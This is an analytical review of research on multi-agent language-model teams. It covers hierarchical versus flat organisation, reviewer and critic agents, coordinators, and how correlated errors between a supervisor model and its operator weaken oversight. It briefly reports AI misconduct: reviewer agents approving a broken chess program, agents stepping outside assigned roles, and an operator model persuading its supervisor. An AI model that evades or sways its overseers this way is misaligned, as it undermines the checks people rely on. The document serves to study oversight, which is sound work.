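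The researchers find some support in another study, in which a layered system called OrgAgent did better than a flat team on questions with short answers, which they think a manager can check easily. But the two studies used different agents, tasks and instructions, so many things besides ease of checking could explain the opposite results.

I still expect something like the rule to hold. A manager with a reliable test would reject sound work less often, and it could give the operator a specific fact to act on instead of a general complaint. The researchers suggest an experiment that would test this, in which a failed check triggers the revision in some runs and the manager's judgement triggers it in others.

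### Flat teams on multiple-choice questions

*Can Lessons From Human Teams Be Applied to Multi-Agent Systems?* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2025) reported a result in favour of flat teams before the Leiden study did. It compared teams of small open models on four tests with fixed answers. Two covered common sense and multi-step reasoning, one covered social situations, and one asked the agents to identify hate speech, including veiled hate speech.

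The flat teams had three, five or seven agents. Each agent answered alone, read the others' answers, reconsidered for a few rounds and then voted. In the hierarchical teams, a leader gave each agent separate instructions, read the answers and sent back corrections of under ten words. The leader also made the final decision and could overrule the majority. Some of these teams had a second layer, with two managers between the leader and four subordinates.

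On average, the flat teams scored 5.26 percentage points higher than the hierarchical teams (p = 0.019). With Llama models, they answered 67% of the multi-step questions correctly, compared with 51% for the hierarchical teams. The advantage was statistically significant on the common-sense and multi-step tests but not on the other two, and on hate speech the hierarchical Mistral teams did better, with 41% to 36%. The size of the advantage is uncertain because the published figures are inconsistent. The accuracy scores imply an average gap of about 8 points, not 5.26. On the social test they imply a gap of 9 or 10 points, but the gap in the significance test is less than 1.

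The study is weaker evidence about the effect of authority than the headline result suggests. The flat agents could read each other's answers and pool their judgement in a vote, which often improves accuracy by itself. In the hierarchical teams, subordinates saw only the question and their instructions, and a single model decided. Testing a flat team that shared answers but let one member decide would have separated these effects.

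Much of the deficit may also come from the extra layer of managers. Muralidharan and colleagues report that teams with two layers scored between 8 and 22 points below teams with a single leader, depending on the test. If their overall averages give the two designs equal weight, the single-leader teams would have scored within about two points of the flat teams on all four tests. The Leiden team had only one manager, so it most closely resembles the single-leader teams in this earlier study, which may have scored almost the same as the flat teams.

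All four tests in this study had answer keys, and the flat teams' advantage was clearest on the two that weren't social. Agachan and colleagues nonetheless count the study as evidence that flat teams do better on open-ended and social tasks. The result can still fit their rule if the rule depends on whether the manager itself can check an answer, because the leader couldn't consult the researchers' answer keys.

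## Simulated companies and layered review

Two years before Anthropic gave its shop a chief executive, researchers were running simulated software firms staffed by language models. These firms had managers, reviewers and testers, but in a later test most of one firm's programs didn't work. Newer systems kept the company structure and added layers of review, and some of the strongest reported results in favour of supervision by models come from two of them.

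### ChatDev's division of labour

*ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) simulated a company by giving ChatGPT-3.5 a different job description for each employee. A request for a game went through design, coding, completion of unfinished parts, review and testing. At each step, two agents talked for up to ten rounds, one giving instructions and the other doing the work. According to *Think-on-Process* (2024), which builds on ChatDev, the chief executive and the chief technology officer worked together on the design. The chief executive so mostly directed, while a reviewer and a tester checked the work. The reviewer read the programmer's code, and the tester passed on the error messages from running it.

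Qian and colleagues scored each system's programs by multiplying three numbers: the share without unfinished placeholders, the share that ran, and how closely the code matched the request in meaning. ChatDev scored 0.40, while GPT-Engineer, a single agent that writes a program in one step, scored 0.14. About 88% of ChatDev's programs ran, compared with 36% of GPT-Engineer's. But ChatDev used three times as many tokens and could fix its code after seeing error messages, so this comparison is weak evidence about supervision.

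The researchers also stopped ChatDev early to see what each step contributed. The score was 0.25 after the first draft, rose to 0.37 after the completion step, stayed there after review, and reached 0.40 after testing. Review raised the share of programs that ran from 74% to 81% but lowered the share without placeholder code from 62.5% to 57.5%. The reviewer's comments improved some programs and damaged others, with almost no net effect. Testing, which gave the programmer real error messages, raised the share that ran to 88%.

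Removing the job descriptions lowered the score the most, to 0.22, and Qian and colleagues conclude that roles matter a great deal. They explain that the programmer agent built graphical interfaces when its role included a preference for them, and otherwise wrote command-line programs. But a single agent with the same preference in its instructions might have done just as well.

### Where the simulated firms went wrong

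None of these scores measures whether a program works as intended. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* using a set of familiar programs, including tic-tac-toe, chess and Sudoku, and ChatDev got only a third of them right. One chess program passed every round of review although it accepted illegal moves. The reviewing agents had checked only superficial things, such as whether the code compiled, and had not tested it against the rules of chess.

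To find out why such teams fail, the researchers studied about 200 records of seven systems at work. Human annotators read more than 150 of them and sorted the problems they found into 14 kinds of failure. When three annotators independently labelled the same five records, their agreement was only 0.24, where 1 is perfect. After they rewrote the definitions, their agreement on new records was 0.92 and then 0.84. OpenAI's o1 model labelled the remaining records. In a test against the human labels, o1 found 77% of the failures that people had marked, and people agreed with 83% of the failures it reported.

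| Origin of the failure | Share of all failures | Most frequent kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and system design | 41.8% | Repeating steps (17.1%), departing from the task's requirements (11.0%), not recognising that the task is finished (9.8%) |
| Coordination between agents | 36.9% | Acting against its own reasoning (14.0%), guessing instead of asking (11.7%), drifting off the task (7.2%) |
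| Verification | 21.3% | Stopping too early (7.8%), checking too little or not at all (6.8%), checking wrongly (6.7%) |

These shares come from the April 2025 version. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the researchers later enlarged the collection to more than 1,600 records. Each share changed by less than five percentage points.

The 21% for verification understates how much the reviewers missed. Cemri and colleagues counted a mistake under its origin even if a reviewer later let it through, so some of the other 79% also got past a reviewer. Their 14 kinds of failure also don't distinguish between rejecting sound work and approving faulty work. Systems with a dedicated reviewer, such as ChatDev, generally had fewer failures than systems without one, but the systems worked on different tasks, so this is weak evidence that reviewers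 reduced failures.

Agents rarely defied the hierarchy. In ChatDev, the chief product officer sometimes ended a discussion without the chief executive's agreement, but departures from an assigned role made up only 0.5% of all failures, and ignoring another agent's input made up 0.2%. Missing information was a more common problem. In one case, a supervisor told an operator to log in to a phone app with an email address. The operator had seen documentation showing that the username was a phone number, but it didn't mention this and the supervisor didn't ask, so the logins kept failing.

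Cemri and colleagues then tried to improve ChatDev, keeping the same model (GPT-4o) and requests. Clearer role instructions raised its success rate by 9.4 percentage points, and an additional check on whether the program met the user's overall aims raised it by 15.6 points. Because the model stayed the same, this is better evidence that reviewing helps than the original comparison with GPT-Engineer. But the new check also required more computation, and the gains correspond to three and five more programs out of 32. The researchers call the improvements statistically significant, but if ChatDev built each program only once, chance could plausibly produce gains of this size.

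They also argue that stronger models will not be enough, because even capable people fail in a badly designed organisation. That may be right, but their evidence comes from models of the GPT-4o and Claude 3 generation. Newer models may be less likely to repeat a finished step or overlook a requirement, so the shares in the table could be quite different today.

### OrgAgent's three layers

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *OrgAgent*, report much larger gains from a company structure, on questions with short answers. Their system has three layers:

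- In the governance layer, a chief executive, a technology chief and an operations chief choose what kind of specialist should draft the answer and how much review it should get.
- In the execution layer, a drafter answers the question and a reviewer decides whether the answer needs revision. A second specialist can help with difficult parts.
- In the compliance layer, one agent writes the final answer in the form the test requires, and another checks only the format.

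The researchers compared this layered team with a single agent and with a flat team. The flat team had the same roles, but its agents worked as equals in one shared discussion.

They used three tests. SQuAD 2.0 asks questions about a passage, some of which the passage doesn't answer. MuSiQue requires facts from several paragraphs. MuSR uses long stories, such as murder mysteries, and the reader has to infer the answer from scattered hints. The SQuAD and MuSiQue scores measure how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer, and the MuSR score is the percentage of correct answers.

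| Test | Model | Single agent | Flat team | Layered team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | GPT-5 mini | 31 | 29 | 63 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | GPT-OSS-120B | 27 | 31 | 63 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Llama 3.1 8B | 25 | 28 | 45 |
| MuSiQue | GPT-5 mini | 51 | 50 | 69 |
| MuSiQue | GPT-OSS-120B | 38 | 48 | 58 |
| MuSiQue | Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 15 | 33 |
| MuSR | GPT-5 mini | 29 | 62 | 65 |
| MuSR | GPT-OSS-120B | 51 | 69 | 60 |
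| MuSR | Llama 3.1 8B | 10 | 37 | 34 |

The layered team beat the flat team in seven of the nine comparisons and used 46% to 79% fewer tokens, so extra computation can't explain that advantage. It beat the single agent in all nine, but used 4 to 22 times as many tokens. A single agent might have closed some of the performance gap by answering several times and choosing the most common answer.

Formatting could also explain part of the gain. If the reference answer is two words long, a correct ten-word sentence containing both scores only 33 out of 100, because the other eight words are not in the reference. The single agents scored between 25 and 31 on SQuAD, so many of their answers may have been right but wordy. The layered team had a separate stage for writing the answer in the required form. *MASLab* (2025) attributed between 22% and 57% of failures in AgentVerse, another multi-agent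 system, to badly formatted output, depending on the test.

The flat team also had a format check and an agent that wrote the final answer, so formatting is a less obvious explanation for its low scores. But that agent worked within the shared discussion, which may have made its answers less concise. Wang and colleagues could easily test this by passing the single agent's and the flat team's answers through OrgAgent's compliance layer.

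The layered team was better at declining to answer questions that had no answer, though it still answered most of them. With its automatic settings, it declined between 19% and 37%, depending on the model, while the flat team declined at most 3% and the single agent declined none. If half of the SQuAD questions had no answer, the difference in declined questions would account for about 10 points of the layered team's 35-point lead over the flat team with GPT-5 mini, and about 18 points of its 32-point lead with GPT-OSS.

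The researchers measured refusals only on questions without an answer, so we don't know how often the layered team withheld a correct answer. They also didn't measure how often the reviewer sent back a correct draft. Any harm from such false rejections is already included in the overall scores, so on SQuAD and MuSiQue the benefits of the whole design outweighed it. But the design also changed who drafted the answer, what each agent could read and how the final answer was written, so those benefits may not all come from review.

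Another result suggests that long review was not the main cause. When Wang and colleagues put strict limits on the agents' work, the layered team used less than half as many tokens on SQuAD and still scored far above the flat team. They conclude that the structure produced most of the benefit on this test. The reviewer may still have contributed, but the choice of drafter, the shorter context and the final formatting could explain the gain at least as well.

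### A team of rivals

Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues (2026), in *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals*, describe a system with more than 50 agents that analyses companies' financial data. They work for Isotopes AI and report results from its paying customers.

A planner breaks a request into steps and writes down what would count as success, and the user approves the plan. Other agents then write code to carry it out. The code runs separately from the models, which receive summaries of the results instead of the raw data. Critics check the code, the charts and the finished analysis, and each can block the work and send it back. A critic usually runs on a different company's model from the agent it is checking. If the work keeps failing, the system returns to the user for a new plan.

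The researchers claim that the system intercepts over 90% of errors before users see them. The critics passed the work at the first attempt in 130 of 522 customer sessions and sent it back in the other 392. Users did not reject the final result in 351 of those 392, which gives an interception rate of 89.5%. The paper's figures of 90.8% and 92.1% are shares of all 522 sessions, including the 130 in which the critics found nothing to intercept.

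The definition of an error is a more serious problem. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues counted an error whenever a critic sent work back, without independently checking that anything was wrong. A critic that rejected every first draft and approved every second one would score almost perfectly, provided the users were satisfied. Users might also accept an analysis with a wrong total because they didn't notice it.

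The researchers acknowledge that they couldn't measure false rejections, because nobody had established which drafts were correct. They argue that the problem corrects itself because later attempts move towards approval, but approved work can still be wrong. If many of the 392 rejected drafts were sound, the system both made and caught fewer errors than the paper reports.

Some of the real errors would have been found without a critic. The code critic accounted for 337 of the 351 successful recoveries, and the errors it caught included syntax errors and incorrect calls to other software. Running the code reveals many such faults, and a single agent can read the error message and try again.

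Further attempts, excluding the critics' first review, used 38.6% of the credits customers paid for the 392 sessions. The 109 sessions that needed six or more extra rounds used 68% of the credits spent on retries, so a stricter limit on revision loops would have saved a lot of money, though it might also have prevented some of the recoveries.

The researchers ran one direct comparison with a single agent. The task was to match nine invoices with a company's accounts and find a $40 discrepancy. The single agent succeeded in 6 of 10 trials and the full system in 18 of 20. If the two were equally good, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in seven. The full system took 4.2 minutes on average, and the single agent took one or two.

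The researchers asked the single agent to verify its work in five trials where it had found the right answer, and in three of them it switched to a wrong one. This is a reason to prefer a separate critic to self-checking, although five trials are very few. The main comparison doesn't isolate the critics' effect, because the full system also had its own planner, a different way of handling data and several models. The researchers call their baselines illustrative. A fairer trial would give the single agent the same tools and computing budget. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer* cites a 2026 study by Xu and colleagues in which single agents with the same tools and background documents often did as well as teams, at much lower cost.

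### Why checkable answers may favour review

Reviewing an answer is easier when the reviewer can compare it with evidence. If a passage dates a treaty to 1648 and the draft answer is 1658, the reviewer only has to find the right sentence, and the drafter can correct the date without changing anything else. This improves every rate in the earlier formula except the operator's own error rate. The managers in the Leiden experiment had no such evidence when they judged whether a laptop report was good enough.

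OrgAgent's results fit this explanation. On SQuAD, where a single passage contains the evidence, the layered team led the flat team by 17 to 35 points. On MuSiQue, where the evidence is spread over several paragraphs, it led by 9 to 19 points. On MuSR, where the reader has to infer the answer, it was 2 points ahead with one model and 3 and 10 points behind with the other two. But SQuAD and MuSiQue are also the tests where concise wording raises the score, so better formatting could have produced much the same pattern.

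Short answers alone don't seem to be enough. Wang and colleagues report smaller gains on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, which covers many academic subjects. They suggest that a fixed list of options leaves less for a team to do. Another possible reason is that these questions usually come without a source text, so a reviewer can only offer a second opinion. The leader in the study by Muralidharan and colleagues was in a similar position, and flat teams did better overall in that study.

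At Isotopes AI, the code critic could look for specific faults, and it resolved 337 of 392 sessions. The output critic had to judge whether the finished analysis met the user's request, and it resolved only 7 of the 48 sessions that reached it. Those 48 were probably harder, since the earlier critics had not resolved them, so the gap in ability may be smaller than it looks.

In one case, the code critic detected that the system had failed to extract invoice numbers from healthcare bills, and the system needed four attempts to get them. Without this check, the later steps would have run normally and produced plausible but incomplete results. But a fixed rule against empty fields would also have caught the fault.

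The 41 analyses that users rejected had passed every critic. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues attribute the rejections to ambiguous requests, matters of taste, and unusual cases such as a company's own fiscal calendar. The critics lacked the information to recognise these problems. The researchers estimate that another critic as effective as the output critic would have prevented only 6 of the 41 rejections.

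## Central coordinators across many tasks and in large groups

OrgAgent and the Isotopes AI system each tested one way of organising a team. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared five arrangements on six kinds of task. Teams with a central coordinator did far better than a single agent at financial analysis, about the same on three other tasks, and worse on two. They also limited errors much better than unsupervised agents working side by side, but this doesn't mean they made fewer errors than a single agent.

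### Five ways to organise the same agents

The researchers, from Google and MIT, built these designs:

- A single agent does the whole task itself.
- In an independent team, three agents work in parallel without any contact. The software joins their outputs together without comparing them or taking a vote.
- In a centralised team, a coordinator divides the task among three operators, reads their results and can send them back to work, for up to five rounds.
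- In a decentralised team, three agents debate for three rounds and try to agree. This is a flat team.
- In a hybrid team, a coordinator directs the operators, who can also message each other.

The main experiment used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from the small GPT-5 nano to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All agents in a team ran on the same model. The revised version of the study covers 260 combinations of model, design and test.

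Every design had the same tools and task instructions. Kim and colleagues also tried to equalise computation by giving each team member fewer steps, and they report an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt for every design. The match was probably incomplete. According to their appendix, a single agent was allowed 10 steps, while the three operators under a coordinator were allowed up to 45 in total. Single agents also solved about three times as many tasks per token as centralised teams. If the teams did use more computation, their results are less impressive.

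### Where a coordinator helped and where it hurt

The table gives the average share of tasks solved. Some of the figures for independent teams are calculated from published percentage changes.

| Test | Single agent | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (questions for a junior analyst) | 35% | 55% | 63% | 61% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding facts across websites) | 32% | 21% | 32% | 35% |
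| WorkBench (office tasks such as email and scheduling) | 63% | 56% | 62% | 66% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 52% | 44% | 51% | 49% |
| Terminal-Bench (working from a command line) | 34% | 35% | 28% | 32% |
| PlanCraft (making items in the game Minecraft) | 57% | 17% | 28% | 33% |

Across all six tests, the single agent averages about 46% and the centralised team 44%. Without Finance Agent, the averages are 48% and 40%, so most of the evidence for using a coordinator comes from that one test.

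Financial questions are easy to divide. In one example, a coordinator sent one agent to read about regulation, another to read company filings and a third to assess the effect on operations. A single agent had to research these topics one at a time and made little progress on any of them. But most of the gain over a single agent did not require a coordinator. Independent teams scored 20 points higher, and the coordinator added only another 8. The flat team came within about 2 points of the centralised one.

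PlanCraft tasks involve few steps, and each depends on the one before. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A coordinator asked one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although every agent could already see the inventory. Only the third agent's job, crafting the wall, was necessary. Kim and colleagues think the agents' messages used up tokens they needed for planning. But if the teams had more computation than the single agent, dividing the task may itself have caused the trouble. Dai and Mohammadi saw something similar when strong models failed to repair two connected faults on a chip after splitting the job into separate instructions.

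The loss on Terminal-Bench is harder to explain. The researchers suggest it happened because the agents had only two tools, which left little for a coordinator to organise. Yet they also conclude that coordination hurts performance most on tasks with many tools. The evidence for that conclusion is weak, because the effect is no longer statistically significant once they allow for having only six tests.

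The coordinator did better on web searches with three newer models. GPT-5.2 rose from 45% alone to 48% in a centralised team, Gemini 3 Pro from 36% to 44%, and Gemini 3 Flash from 34% to 48%. So a coordinator can help with searching, even though the average in the table is near zero.

### When one agent is already good enough

Teams generally helped most where a single agent did badly. In the researchers' statistical model, extra agents are more likely to hurt than help once a single agent scores above about 45%. The earlier break-even formula gives a reason to expect such a threshold.

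Kim and colleagues checked the rule on the software and command-line tests. In 15 of 16 cases, it correctly predicted whether the best of the four team designs would beat a single agent. But a user has to choose a design before seeing the results, so the scores for centralised teams alone are more useful. Where the single agent solved at least half the tasks, the centralised team did worse in all eight cases. Where the single agent solved 40% or fewer, the centralised team did better in five cases, worse in two and the same in two. In one further case, the single agent scored exactly 45% and the centralised team scored 10%.

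Luck could produce some of this pattern. Each score covers only 20 tasks, so an agent that would normally solve half of them might solve 60% in one run. That score would put the agent further above the threshold and make the team look worse by comparison. The term in the statistical model that produces the 45% figure is also no longer statistically significant when the researchers allow for similarities between results from the same test. The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), calls the threshold a practical rule for choosing a design, not a universal principle.

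*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) tested the rule on customer service, which the original study did not cover. Simulated customers contacted an airline, a shop or a phone company. In the team, a coordinator talked to the customer, a second agent looked up and changed records, and a third advised on company policy. All three ran on the same model as the single agent they were compared with.

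The team scored 28 points lower than the single agent on average, with a plausible range of 12 to 44 points. It did worse in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and business that passed the researchers' technical checks, and tied in the other. In the two cases where the single agent was weak enough for the rule to predict a benefit, the team scored 13 and 22 points lower. It also did not measurably reduce wrongful changes to company records, the kind of mistake whose prevention would best justify extra agents. With no limit on tokens, the team at best matched the single agent, using 5.5 times as many tokens.

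Part of this failure comes from how Yang and Shi built the team. The coordinator had no descriptions of the tools that the second agent would use. When the coordinator ordered a change to a record, the second agent carried out the order exactly as written only about a quarter of the time. No agent could veto a change, and although Yang and Shi designed a version with a veto, they didn't test it. Their result is a reason for caution about dividing a conversation among several agents, but it provides little evidence about whether a well-informed reviewer would help.

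### What "error amplification" measures

Kim and colleagues use the term "error amplification" for two different measures. One compares how often a team and a single agent fail:

task-level error amplification = team's failure rate / single agent's failure rate

A ratio above 1 means that the team fails more often than one agent would. The researchers estimate the ratio at roughly 1.1 to 1.3.

The paper's trace-level measure gives much larger numbers. It uses the agents' logs to estimate how much extra work coordination failures create. A single agent scores 1.0, a centralised team 4.4, a hybrid team 5.1, a decentralised team 7.8 and an independent team 17.2.

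The single agents failed on about half of the tasks, so independent teams could not have failed 17 times as often. Google's summary, *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026), could suggest that they did, because it describes error amplification as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a general limit. If n agents work on separate parts of a task and a mistake in any part spoils the result, the team fails at most n times as often as one agent, so a team of three fails at most three times as often.

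The trace-level figure is also of little use for judging when a coordinator helps. Kim and colleagues calculated one value for each design and applied it to all six tests. After they accounted for other differences between the teams, this value did not predict success on its own, but it had some predictive power in combination with the single agent's score.

The independent team is also a weak baseline. It joins three outputs without a vote, so any agent's mistake can end up in the answer. A majority vote might have removed many of these mistakes with little extra computation, and would have made a fairer comparison with the coordinator.

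Even if the coordinator does contain errors well, that benefit is measured against an unsupervised group. On PlanCraft, the centralised team solved 28% of the tasks and the independent team 17%, but one agent alone solved 57%. A company that has to run several agents at once therefore has some reason to add a coordinator. If the company could use one agent instead, the case for a team is weaker, because the coordinator's team did not outperform a single agent on most of these tests.

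Some evidence suggests that coordinators corrected mistakes a single agent would have made. Centralised teams overlooked information they had already established at a rate of 8.3%, compared with a baseline of 16% to 25%, and contradicted themselves at a rate of 9.1%, compared with 12% to 19%. Yet these teams didn't solve more tasks overall, so other problems must have offset the benefit of making fewer such mistakes. Badly divided work, as in the diorite example, is a likely cause.

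### Weak coordinators over strong operators

Kim and colleagues also mixed strong and weak models on the web-search test. In all three model families, the team did slightly better when the weaker model coordinated and the stronger ones searched. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the coordinator's judgement mattered most.

| Strong and weak model | Strong coordinator, weak operators | Weak coordinator, strong operators | All strong |
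|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano | 19% | 21% | 34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 3.7 | 37% | 42% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash | 18% | 23% | 37% |

These gaps of two to five points could be chance on a test of 100 tasks. The teams also differ in how many strong models they have: a team with strong operators has three strong models and one weak one, while a team with a strong coordinator has one strong model and three weak ones. The number of strong models may matter more than which jobs they do.

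The published figures conflict on whether a weak coordinator can do better than a strong one when the operators are equally strong. One chart shows the all-Sonnet 4.5 team scoring 32%, and the researchers use that figure to report that putting Sonnet 3.7 in charge improved the result by 31%. A table in the same study implies that the all-Sonnet 4.5 team scored 43%, which would make the team with the weak coordinator slightly worse. With the OpenAI and Google models, replacing the strong coordinator with a weak one lowered the score by 13 and 14 points. These results are poor evidence for choosing a weak coordinator.

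The results still appear to conflict with the coding and chip-repair experiments, in which strong managers of weak operators did better than the reverse, but the jobs were different. In Liu's coding system, the supervisor diagnosed the fault and specified the edits, so it did much of the difficult thinking before the operator began. In a web search, the operators choose what to look for, read the pages and decide what to believe. If they miss the relevant page, even an excellent coordinator can't use the information on it. The stronger model probably belongs in whichever role makes the hardest judgements, which may be the coordinator's or an operator's.

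### A lead agent for parallel research

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that plans an investigation, assigns separate questions to several other agents, and decides from their findings whether to search further. Anthropic reported that with the stronger Claude Opus 4 leading and Claude Sonnet 4 searching, the system outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal test. One task was to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The lead agent divided up the search and the system found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly in sequence and failed.

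Anthropic doesn't publish the scores behind the 90.2% improvement, so it could be a rise from 10% to 19% or from 50% to 95%. It reports that teams use about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and single agents about 4 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many tokens as one agent. On a related web-search test, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic concludes that teams work mainly because they help spend enough tokens on the problem. A better test of the lead agent's contribution would compare the team with a single agent that uses a similar number of tokens, perhaps by searching several times from a fresh start.

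Early versions of the lead agent delegated poorly. They started 50 operators for simple questions. When the lead agent asked only for research on "the semiconductor shortage", one operator investigated the 2021 shortage of car chips, while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. Anthropic's engineers changed the instructions so that every operator received an objective, a format for its answer, suggested sources and clear limits on its task. They also added rules for matching effort to the question, such as using a single agent for a simple fact and more than ten operators for complex research.

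These failures involved the lead agent's instructions to its subagents, and the main fixes improved those instructions. The lead agent also does a limited review when it decides whether the findings are sufficient, but Anthropic doesn't report what share of errors this review catches. The lead agent can't correct a subagent during a search because it waits for the whole group to finish before continuing. Anthropic considers most coding less suitable for this design because fewer parts of the work can proceed independently.

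### Larger groups

A coordinator can read only what fits in its context window. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) writes this limit as N × m ≤ W, where N is the number of operators, m is the length of each operator's message and W is the size of the window. Eighty operators sending 2,500 tokens each would fill a window of 200,000 tokens, the size in Anthropic's research system. Shorter messages would take up less space but leave out more detail. Intermediate managers could condense the messages, but each summary could lose something important.

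Coordination also takes time. Kim and colleagues' formula, fitted to small teams, predicts about 157 turns for a team of ten, compared with 7 for a single agent. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), software-building teams of around eight agents used the fewest tokens per agent, although token use doesn't measure the quality of the software.

Large groups can keep improving as agents are added, even without a coordinator, at least on some tasks. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) describes a system whose results kept improving up to 128 agents. The agents publish their findings in a shared store and cite the messages they find useful, but no agent assigns work or ranks the results. If an agent fails, it publishes nothing and the others continue. In Anthropic's research system, by contrast, one slow agent can hold up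 the whole team.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports an experiment in which a partly centralised group of 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. The agents shared information on a forum and reviewed one another's findings, while a separate agent decided which findings were new and valid. With Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Agents that each searched an assigned part of the code without communicating found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens.

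About half of the flaws the group found were outside the parts of the code assigned to the independent agents. Within those parts, the group and the independent agents seem to have found similar numbers of flaws per token. The group's main advantage may therefore have been that it could search other parts of the code. Anthropic doesn't report how many findings the judging agent rejected or how many of its decisions were wrong.

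### A chief executive for a swarm of game developers

Agents can usually look for different security flaws independently. Work on a large piece of software is harder to divide, because a change to one part can break another. According to computer scientist Diyi Yang, quoted in Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, the best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when they share work with even one partner.

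In the same 2026 report, Anthropic tested whether groups of up to 80 agents could build a text-based fantasy game for web browsers. Each agent had its own virtual computer, and the group shared a forum and a code repository. The groups worked for 12 hours under one of three prompts. The baseline prompt told agents to form teams and work together. Another specified the teams, such as core programming, artistic direction and play testing. The "CEO hierarchy" prompt made one agent chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it.

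Anthropic reports that the prompts made little difference and that all the games were bad. They ran at speeds unsuitable for people, had interfaces that were impossible to understand, and were very hard to learn. With results this poor, we can't learn much about the value of a chief executive from the quality of the games. A hierarchy might still have reduced duplicated work or helped agents combine their code, even if the games were bad.

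Anthropic did measure how the agents combined their code. Agents propose changes as pull requests, which must be merged before the code becomes part of the main version. The researchers tracked the share of pull requests that the group merged and how much the agents worked on each other's files.

Results varied widely by model. In groups of 80, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 proposals and Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but both groups merged few of them. The agents often made conflicting changes and then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their proposals, largely because they kept to their own files and hardly worked together. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and merged most of their changes.

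The published charts average these measures over the three prompts, so they can't show whether the chief executive improved coordination or whether its effect differed between models. The experiment also appears not to have tested a single agent building the game alone, so it can't show whether any of these groups did better than one agent would have.

It is also unclear how much supervision took place. The prompt gave the chief executive the right to assign work, but Anthropic doesn't mention any power to reject changes or any software that enforced its orders. With 80 agents, it had 79 others to direct. It may have assigned tasks badly, or the others may have ignored it. They might also have made much the same choices without it, since identical agents tend to act alike. In an early version, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their branch of the code the same name. To separate these possibilities,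 Anthropic would need to publish the results for each prompt, along with what the chief executive assigned and whether the other agents did it.

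## Why a supervisor shares its operator's mistakes

A supervisor helps most when it and its operator make mistakes on different cases. Two copies of one model may well make mistakes on the same cases, which Anthropic gave as one reason why Seymour Cash was a poor manager of Claudius. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that a supervising model can inherit the biases of the agents it monitors, and that several supervisors can then fail together. The paper reports no experiments, but simple arithmetic shows how much shared mistakes would weaken supervision, and other researchers have measured how common they are.

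### The cost of correlated errors

Suppose an operator gets a share e of its cases wrong, and a supervisor misjudges a share s of them by approving faulty work or rejecting sound work. If the two go wrong independently, both fail on e × s of the cases. The correlation k measures any tendency to fail on the same cases more often than that:

k = (share of cases where both fail − e s) / √(e(1 − e) s(1 − s))

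The top line is the overlap beyond chance. Dividing by the bottom line puts the result on a scale where 0 means no extra overlap and 1 means that the two fail on exactly the same cases. Rearranging the formula gives the share of cases in which a mistake gets past both:

both fail = e s + k √(e(1 − e) s(1 − s))

If the operator and supervisor each err on 20% of cases, both err on 4% of cases when the correlation between their errors is 0, on 12% when it is 0.5 and on 20% when it is 1.

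The overlap also determines the catch rate and false-rejection rate used in the earlier calculation. The last column below assumes, as before, that the operator fixes 80% of the errors reported to it and spoils 25% of the correct work it has to redo.

| Correlation k | Both fail | Operator's errors caught | Sound work rejected | Errors left after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% | 20% | 11.2% |
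| 0.5 | 12% | 40% | 10% | 15.6% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 20% |

When a supervisor and its operator are equally accurate, each 0.1 increase in the correlation between their mistakes removes a tenth of the supervisor's benefit. The supervisor also rejects less correct work, because more of its mistakes are approvals of faulty work. A supervisor that shares its operator's blind spots therefore approves most of the work and causes little friction, so a company could easily mistake it for a good supervisor.

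The calculation treats every case as clearly right or wrong and reduces the overlap to one average. It also assumes that the operator can't persuade the supervisor to change its mind, though Claudius did persuade Cash.

A more accurate supervisor can still be useful when its errors overlap completely with the operator's. If it errs on only 5% of cases and the operator errs on 20%, it catches at least three quarters of the operator's errors even if all its own mistakes are among them. (In that situation k can't reach 1, because the two don't fail equally often.)

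Models that have nothing in common can also make correlated errors. Suppose half the cases are so easy that neither model fails, while on the other half each fails 40% of the time, independently of the other. Each model then fails on 20% of all cases, but both fail on 8%, rather than the 4% expected if their errors were uncorrelated overall, so k is 0.25. Replacing the supervisor with an unrelated model of the same ability would not reduce this part of the overlap.

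### How much models' mistakes overlap

Kohli (2026) measured k directly in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven developers read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common answer counted as correct. Across pairs of models, k averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. If an operator and supervisor each err on 20% of cases, a correlation of 0.39 would lower the catch rate from 80% to 49%.

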